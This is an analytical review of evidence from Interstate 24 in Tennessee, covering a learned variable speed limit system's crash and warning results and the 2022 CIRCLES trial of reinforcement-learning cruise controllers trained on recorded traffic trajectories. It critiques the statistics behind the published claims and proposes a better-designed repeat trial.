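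When evaluated with radar data, the policy seems to give 98% of the necessary warnings. The controller receives radar readings averaged over 90 seconds. With a steady flow of vehicles, if traffic moves at 20 mph for 30 of those seconds and at 50 mph for the other 60, the average is 40 mph. The policy may then miss the slow traffic, and an evaluation that uses the same data won't count the error. The camera data reveal it. Any agency that evaluates a controller with the controller's own input data could overstate its performance in the same way.

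The same averaging also reduces the policy's performance. With camera data as input, the policy gave 94.0% of the necessary warnings without retraining. Separate limits for each lane would have raised this to 96.1%, but the department requires the same limit in every lane.

The policy also reacted faster to unexpected congestion, such as the queue behind a crash. Researchers marked 546 such events in radar data from January to June 2024. The policy took less than a minute to respond on average, while the older rule took 2.15 minutes. Entries in the control centre's database appeared more than nine minutes after congestion began. The researchers took the start times from the radar data, so these delays leave out the time between a crash and the first slow reading.

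Some control-room staff now treat a lowered limit as a sign that something has happened and check the nearest camera. Their published opinions are little help in judging the learned policy, though. Only one of the four people who answered the Tennessee Department of Transportation's survey commented on the decision-support software, and the questions covered the months up to 8 March 2024, when the older rule still controlled the signs.

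### Did the signs prevent crashes?

The abstract of the 2025 paper reports a 26% lower crash rate, based on a comparison of the year before the signs went live on 20 June 2023 with the year after. The comparison separates crashes near an active sign (one showing a reduced limit) from crashes near an inactive one. For the earlier year, the team estimated when signs would have been active by running old radar data through the algorithm.

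| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Sign inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The 26% appears to be the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise. If crashes near inactive signs show what would have happened without the system, the correct calculation is (15.8/18.4) / (26.5/23.6) = 0.765, a reduction of 23.5%.

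Chance could explain much of the fall in crashes. Crashes near active signs fell from about 221 a year to 190. If crashes are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 20, so the fall is 1.5 standard errors, and a change at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight. The evidence for the 23.5% reduction is slightly stronger, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 41%, but crashes often cause other crashes, so the true interval is wider.

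The way the team classified crashes is a bigger problem, because the total hardly changed. If errors in the old radar data led the team to wrongly count 2.7 crashes a month as near active signs, correcting the error would leave almost no change in either group. This is a real possibility, because *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025) concluded that the older radar data could not fully represent conditions before the signs, and used another source for speeds.

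The total number of crashes on I-24 held steady while traffic there grew by 6.6%. Over the same period, crashes rose by about 19% on I-65 south of Nashville and 9% on I-40 to the east. The signs may have prevented a similar rise on I-24, although the roads also differ in other ways.

The crash records are also incomplete, so a change in reporting could be mistaken for a change in safety. Over about five months, the control centre's database included only 56% of the crashes that the cameras detected, and the police-based database included 45%.

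These results don't isolate the effect of the learned policy, because it ran for only 104 of the first 366 days after the signs went live. The older rule controlled the signs for most of the remaining days. Yet the headline of the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) credits the system with "a 14 Percent Reduction in Crashes" and omits the condition that a sign was active.

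### Separating the policy from the signs

The Tennessee Department of Transportation also compared crashes in each phase of the project with the average for the same months in two earlier years. This is the only published crash comparison with a separate figure for the learned policy.

| Phase | All crashes | Rear-end crashes | Serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs newly live, June–September 2023 | 448 to 369 (−18%) | 198 to 164 (−17%) | 6 to 4 |
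| Rule-based software, September 2023–February 2024 | 827 to 822 (−1%) | 359 to 359 (0%) | 14 to 17 |
| Learned policy, March–December 2024 | 1,528 to 1,283 (−16%) | 662 to 510 (−23%) | 27 to 30 |

Crashes fell by 245 under the learned policy, which is too large a drop to be due to chance alone. Rear-end crashes, the kind that queue warnings should prevent, fell most. But crashes had fallen by slightly more in the summer of 2023, before the learned policy was in use, and each phase covers different months. The table also has no comparison road, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came from the policy rather than other changes since 2021 and 2022.

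The department reports that the cost of crashes rose by 14% in the learned phase, mainly because of serious injuries, but its figures don't support this explanation. The learned phase had three more serious-injury crashes, which add about $3.8 million at the department's values, and one fewer fatal crash, which saves $13.2 million. There were too few deaths and serious injuries to judge either controller.

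Gu and Han provide the better test of the signs as a whole. They used crash data from the two years before the launch and the two years after it, and used trends on I-40 and I-65 to predict how many crashes would have occurred without the signs. There were 1,130 rear-end crashes, 14.0% fewer than the 1,314 predicted. Crashes that damaged only property were 3.8% below the prediction. The learned policy ran for about two-thirds of the later period, but Gu and Han did not separate the results by algorithm.

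The result for serious injuries is unreliable. The paper's text reports an 18.1% reduction, but its table lists 34 crashes against a prediction of 29.3, which would be a 16% increase. If the prediction is a misprint for 39.3, the reduction would be 13.5%.

Gu and Han also find a much smaller effect on secondary crashes, which happen in the queue or confusion after an earlier crash. The 2025 paper reports a 50% fall, from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. For almost the same two years, Gu and Han count 97 crashes in the first and 78 in the second, a fall of 20%. They count 96 in the following year, the first full one under the learned policy. Their total falls from 213 in the two years before to 174 in the two years after, a drop of 18.3%, though they give it as 13.8%.

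Speed-limit signs have reduced crashes elsewhere too. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026) reports a 9% lower rate of rear-end crashes in Virginia and a 22% lower rate of fatal and injury crashes. An earlier Belgian study, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found 20% fewer rear-end crashes. The 14.0% reduction on I-24 lies between the two rear-end figures, so the signs could plausibly have produced it without any benefit from learning.

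### Delay, compliance and cost

The signs have not shortened journeys. Gu and Han found that the average westbound trip in the peak took 29.7 minutes in the last year before the signs, 32.5 in the first year with them and 31.4 in the second. Congestion began 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer. Travel times had already risen by more than three minutes in the year before the launch, and traffic kept growing, so the signs may not have caused the slowdown. Gu and Han suggest that the signs' cautious settings contributed to it.

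Drivers followed the limits least in the fast lane and on the way into Nashville in the morning. In the slow lane, compliance was almost perfect outside peak hours. These results mostly predate the learned policy, and they are hard to interpret because the posted limits also respond to traffic speed. If drivers slow to 38 mph in a queue and the controller then posts 40, they appear to comply even if none of them read the sign.

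The Tennessee Department of Transportation calculates that the project returns $4.98 in benefits for every dollar spent, while Gu and Han calculate $1.13. The department counts one prevented fatal crash a year, which makes up 44% of its crash savings. Gu and Han leave out fatal crashes because there are too few. The department also assumes a longer life for the equipment and a lower discount rate. Both estimates cover the whole project. By the department's figures, the decision-support software cost $5.8 million of the $74.5 million total, so a different algorithm would change the total cost very little.

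### Where the system stands

The signs are still part of an active project. According to the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor* page, a team manages the motorway and is working to launch the system for the parallel main road. The department is also looking for sites elsewhere in the state, and says it has made the software configurable enough to run there.

It is less clear whether the policy has learned anything since its launch. The Tennessee Department of Transportation says that the software no longer needs simulation models and is "now learning from real-world scenarios and data inputs". The team's two papers describe a policy that the team extracted from the simulator and surrounded with fixed rules, and neither describes retraining on road data. If the team has since retrained the policy on records from I-24, it has not published the method or a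 comparison with the original.

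## What did the 100-vehicle motorway trial show about training on recorded trajectories?

In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium put 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24, the motorway that later got the learned speed limits. The consortium wanted to smooth stop-and-go waves, which waste fuel and grow in dense traffic when each driver brakes a little harder than the one in front. Most of the cars ran a policy that had learned to drive behind vehicles replayed from recordings of real I-24 traffic.

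The trial showed that a policy trained on recorded trajectories can run in ordinary cars among ordinary drivers. How much fuel the policy saved is still unclear, because the main paper describes a few individual traffic waves and gives no overall figure.

### A recorded leader with simulated followers

Researchers drove an instrumented car along 14.5 kilometres of the motorway and recorded its speed and position. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) report 60 drives towards Nashville, totalling 8.8 hours, in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the main paper on the trial. In the simulator, the recorded car leads a single line of traffic at exactly its original speeds. The learned controller drives the next car, and modelled human drivers follow it.

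The policy is trained in a simulator, where the program can try any acceleration and compute how the following cars react. But the traffic waves that reach the controlled car come from recordings of real traffic. The method needs no recorded control actions, and it can calculate the reward from the simulated cars' movements. Because the simulator models only one line of cars, it can simulate about 200 seconds of traffic per second, while a full simulation of the road would have to move thousands of vehicles.

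*Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) had already used real trajectories to train a wave-damping controller. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) still uses this idea, placing its controlled car third in line behind a leader that follows a fixed speed profile from the US Environmental Protection Agency's standard test cycles.

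### Learning to absorb a wave

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on four of the I-24 recordings, chosen because they contained waves. Each recording lasts 8 to 20 minutes, and each training run used a random 50-second piece. The controlled car had 24 modelled drivers behind it. If each driver reacts 1.5 seconds after the one in front, braking takes 36 seconds to reach the last car, so a 50-second piece leaves little time for effects at the back to count in training.

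The policy receives the car's speed, the speed of the car in front, the gap between them, and target speeds for the car's current position and for points up to a kilometre ahead. A separate program, the speed planner, calculates these targets from average traffic speeds that the data company INRIX publishes every minute, about three minutes late. The planner averages the speeds over a stretch of road ahead. If traffic is moving at 60 mph for the next half mile and at 20 mph for the half mile after that, the target over the whole mile is 40 mph. A car that slows to 40 mph early opens a gap that it can use up when the cars in front brake.

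The policy outputs an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 metres per second squared, which two safety guards can override. The first guard brakes as hard as the limits allow if the car would reach the one in front within 6 seconds, based on a slight overestimate of the car's own speed. The second makes the car accelerate if the gap exceeds 120 metres or 6 seconds of driving, whichever is longer. When both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the policy can therefore keep any gap between 30 and 180 metres.

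The reward is

reward = −0.06 · E − 0.02 · a² − 0.6 · G − 0.005 · h/v

where E is the average fuel use of the 25 cars and a is the controlled car's acceleration. G is 1 if the gap is outside the limits and 0 otherwise, and h/v is the gap in seconds. A four-second gap therefore costs as much as an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared.

For the evaluation, Lichtlé and colleagues replayed six other recordings in full, with 200 simulated cars each time. The table shows the increase in miles per gallon for the whole line, compared with a line of modelled human drivers. Recording 1 is mostly free-flowing traffic, and recording 6 has many stop-and-go waves.

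| Recording | 10% controlled | 10%, with lane changes | 4% controlled | 4%, with lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 8.4% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 10.9% | 12.6% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 14.7% | 14.5% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 15.0% | 13.2% | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 15.8% | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| 6 | 29.0% | 18.6% | 20.0% | 15.4% |

The abstract reports fuel savings of over 15% with 4% of cars controlled, but a 15% increase in miles per gallon cuts fuel use by only 13%. With lane changes, miles per gallon rose by an average of 9.2% over the six recordings, which means about 8.4% less fuel. The larger gaps also reduced traffic flow, by 5% in recording 6 with lane changes. If 2,000 vehicles an hour arrive at a lane that can just carry them, a 5% drop in flow adds 100 vehicles to the queue every hour.

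Without the speed planner, the gain in recording 6 fell only from 20.0% to 16.9%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from responding smoothly to the car in front.

### What the replay leaves out

In training, the car ahead follows a recorded trajectory and never reacts to the controlled car. This matters less than it would at a traffic signal, because drivers mostly respond to the car ahead, not the one behind. But the recordings come from a road without controlled cars, so they don't show the smoother traffic a car would meet when following several others with the same policy. This situation was covered in the tests with 8 or 20 controlled cars in a line of 200, but not in training.

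Lane changes are a bigger omission, because other drivers tend to move into a large gap. Lichtlé and colleagues left them out of training but added them to the evaluation, using a model fitted to I-24 data. For each car, the model gives the probability that another driver cuts in, based on the gap and the speed of the car in front. At 4% control, adding lane changes halved the gain in recording 5. It increased the gain in recordings 1 and 2, so the effect is hard to predict.

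The followers obey the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how people follow other cars:

acceleration = a · [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)² ]

Here a is the car's maximum acceleration, v is its speed and v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road. The actual gap is s, and s* is the gap the driver wants, which is larger at higher speeds and when the car is closing in on the one in front. The exponent δ sets how sharply acceleration falls off as the car's speed approaches v₀. The researchers chose settings that make waves grow whenever traffic is slower than 18 metres per second (about 40 mph). Real waves also grow, but the estimated fuel saving depends on how fast they grow in the model. If the modelled drivers amplify waves more than real drivers do, there is more fuel to save in the simulator than on the road.

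### A different policy for the real cars

Most of the cars ran a different policy from the one whose results are in the table. Of the 100 cars, 97 were Nissan Rogues, whose electronics did not accept acceleration commands from the team's computer. The team therefore trained another policy in the replay simulator to choose the speed and gap settings of the car's own adaptive cruise control, which follows the car in front automatically. A small computer pressed the cruise-control buttons electronically.

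This policy received the car's speed, the planner's target speed and the current cruise-control settings. It also received a signal showing whether there was a car within about 80 metres ahead, but not that car's distance or speed. The cruise control had this information, but the policy could use it only indirectly, by changing the settings. The team simulated the cruise control with a model fitted to a Nissan Leaf and assumed that it was close enough for the other cars. Any difference between the model and those cars would add to the sim-to-real gap.

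Lee and colleagues describe how the team chose among 12 vehicle controllers, five of them learned, and two versions of the speed planner. The team compared the combinations in simulated traffic waves, bottlenecks and free-flowing traffic. The chosen policy's speed setting had to stay between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent speed, and always between 20 and 73 mph. The manufacturer's cruise control still controlled the following distance and responded when another car cut in.

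The trial ran from 14 to 18 November, according to Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022). The team hired more than 150 drivers and trained them to stay on assigned routes and lanes, where they were to switch the system on. Off the motorway, the system reverted to ordinary cruise control. The cars began leaving at 6:00 so that all 100 would be on the road by 7:30, and drivers repeated their routes for about two hours. The team split the cars between two overlapping routes because a single loop would probably have caused a queue at one of the exits.

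### What happened to the waves

Roadside cameras tracked the traffic, and researchers later used them to check the speed-limit warnings. The team calculated each vehicle's fuel use from its speed, its acceleration and the slope of the road, then mapped fuel use per metre in blocks of 200 metres by 10 seconds. The maps for 16 and 17 November show waves moving backwards through the traffic, with vehicles using extra fuel in them. Many waves persisted, as the team had expected with so few controlled cars.

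Drivers had the controllers on for 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% the next day, when they were more comfortable with the system and the link to the speed planner was more reliable. Lee and colleagues point to a patch of high fuel use at about 8:25 on 16 November, when all the nearby controllers were off. The map for 17 November shows no patch of similar size. In another case, a wave shrank as it passed two cars with their controllers on, grew as it passed four with theirs off, and shrank again at the next cars with theirs on.

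These observations are consistent with the controllers having helped, but they are weak evidence. The patch of high fuel use lies between kilometres 5.0 and 6.5, and the road climbs between kilometres 5 and 6, which raises fuel use on any day. Bad traffic can also switch a controller off, because hard braking ahead or a close cut-in can disengage cruise control. Traffic around inactive controllers may therefore be worse even if active ones have no effect.

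The clearest measurement comes from a Toyota RAV4 whose acceleration followed a hand-written formula rather than a learned policy. A researcher in the passenger seat monitored the controller. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) analyses one wave on 16 November and compares how much speeds varied in front of the car and behind it in the same lane.

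| Length of road compared on each side of the car | Change in speed variance behind the car |
|---|---|
| 200 metres | −74% |
| 400 metres | −66% |
| 600 metres | −62% |
| 800 metres | −46% |
| 1,000 metres | −23% |
| 1,200 metres | −10% |
| 1,400 metres | +5% |

The headline figure of 52% compares 400 metres behind the car with 1,400 metres in front. By either measure, the effect is large close to the car and starts to fade after about 600 metres. Hayat and colleagues also show that the wave continued in a lane without a controlled car, but they don't give the same variance figures for that lane, which would show how much the wave would have changed without the controlled car.

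*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes how the learned policies were developed. Its abstract mentions benefits for traffic flow but doesn't quantify them. A higher-profile claim, that the field tests "suggest" energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars, appears in brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a blog post by the Berkeley team. Even if this figure is right, it applies to traffic near those cars, not to the whole motorway. If the estimate compares traffic near active controllers with traffic elsewhere, part of the difference may also be due to where drivers could keep the system on.

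All these fuel figures depend on models, since nobody measured fuel use in the surrounding cars. On flat roads, the simplified models agree with more detailed simulation software to within 4%. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) tests the models against real vehicles on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. According to the paper, the evaluation of the trial relies heavily on the models' accuracy. The project's goal was to improve energy efficiency by at least 10%, so an error of a few per cent would matter if it differed between smooth and stop-and-go driving.

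*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses a much larger sample of I-24 traffic, but without the 100 cars. It generates more than 500,000 trajectories from speeds observed on weekday mornings over nine weeks from May to July 2024. These trajectories can show how far smoother driving might reduce emissions across many waves, but not how much of that reduction a learned policy would achieve.

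### Why a few controlled cars are hard to evaluate

An earlier experiment had a much clearer result. Twenty-two cars drove around a 260-metre circular track, and a wave soon formed. The wave disappeared when one car switched to automatic control and returned when its driver took over again, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023). On a motorway, new vehicles keep arriving, drivers change lanes and no two waves are the same.

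The controlled cars also affect only part of the traffic. Hayat and colleagues put their expected share of traffic at 1% to 3%. If it was 2%, with cars 25 metres apart in each lane, the next controlled car would be 1,250 metres behind, about twice as far as the RAV4's strong effect reached. If each active controller cut fuel use by 10% for its own car and the 24 behind it, the overall saving would be 5% with every controller on, and 1.9% and 3.9% at the engagement rates of the two days.

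If average fuel use varies by 5% from day to day, detecting a 3.9% saving with the usual 80% power takes about 26 days with the controllers on and 26 with them off. The trial lasted five days. Doubling the number of cars and keeping every controller running on the days on would raise the saving in this example to 10%, which would take about four days on and four days off to detect.

A repeat should therefore use more cars and choose the days with active controllers at random. On the other days, the cars would drive the same routes with the controllers off, so that they added the same amount of traffic. Analysts should classify each day by its planned condition even when drivers switch the system off, because leaving out those periods would remove some of the worst traffic from the data. The repeat should also use one version of the policy throughout. The team built its 2022 system to allow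 overnight changes to the controller, which are useful for development but make the days harder to combine.

On some days of the trial, the controlled cars should use a simple rule that follows the speed planner's target, like one of the 12 controllers the team compared beforehand. Without those days, a successful trial would show that smoother driving saves fuel but not that learning helped. Fuel meters in a sample of the cars behind the controlled cars would reduce the reliance on energy models.

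The same trial could test the replay method directly. Researchers could record leaders' trajectories on the days without control, replay them in the simulator and predict the saving before looking at the results from the days with control. They would need new recordings because the speed-limit signs have changed the traffic on I-24 since the original drives.
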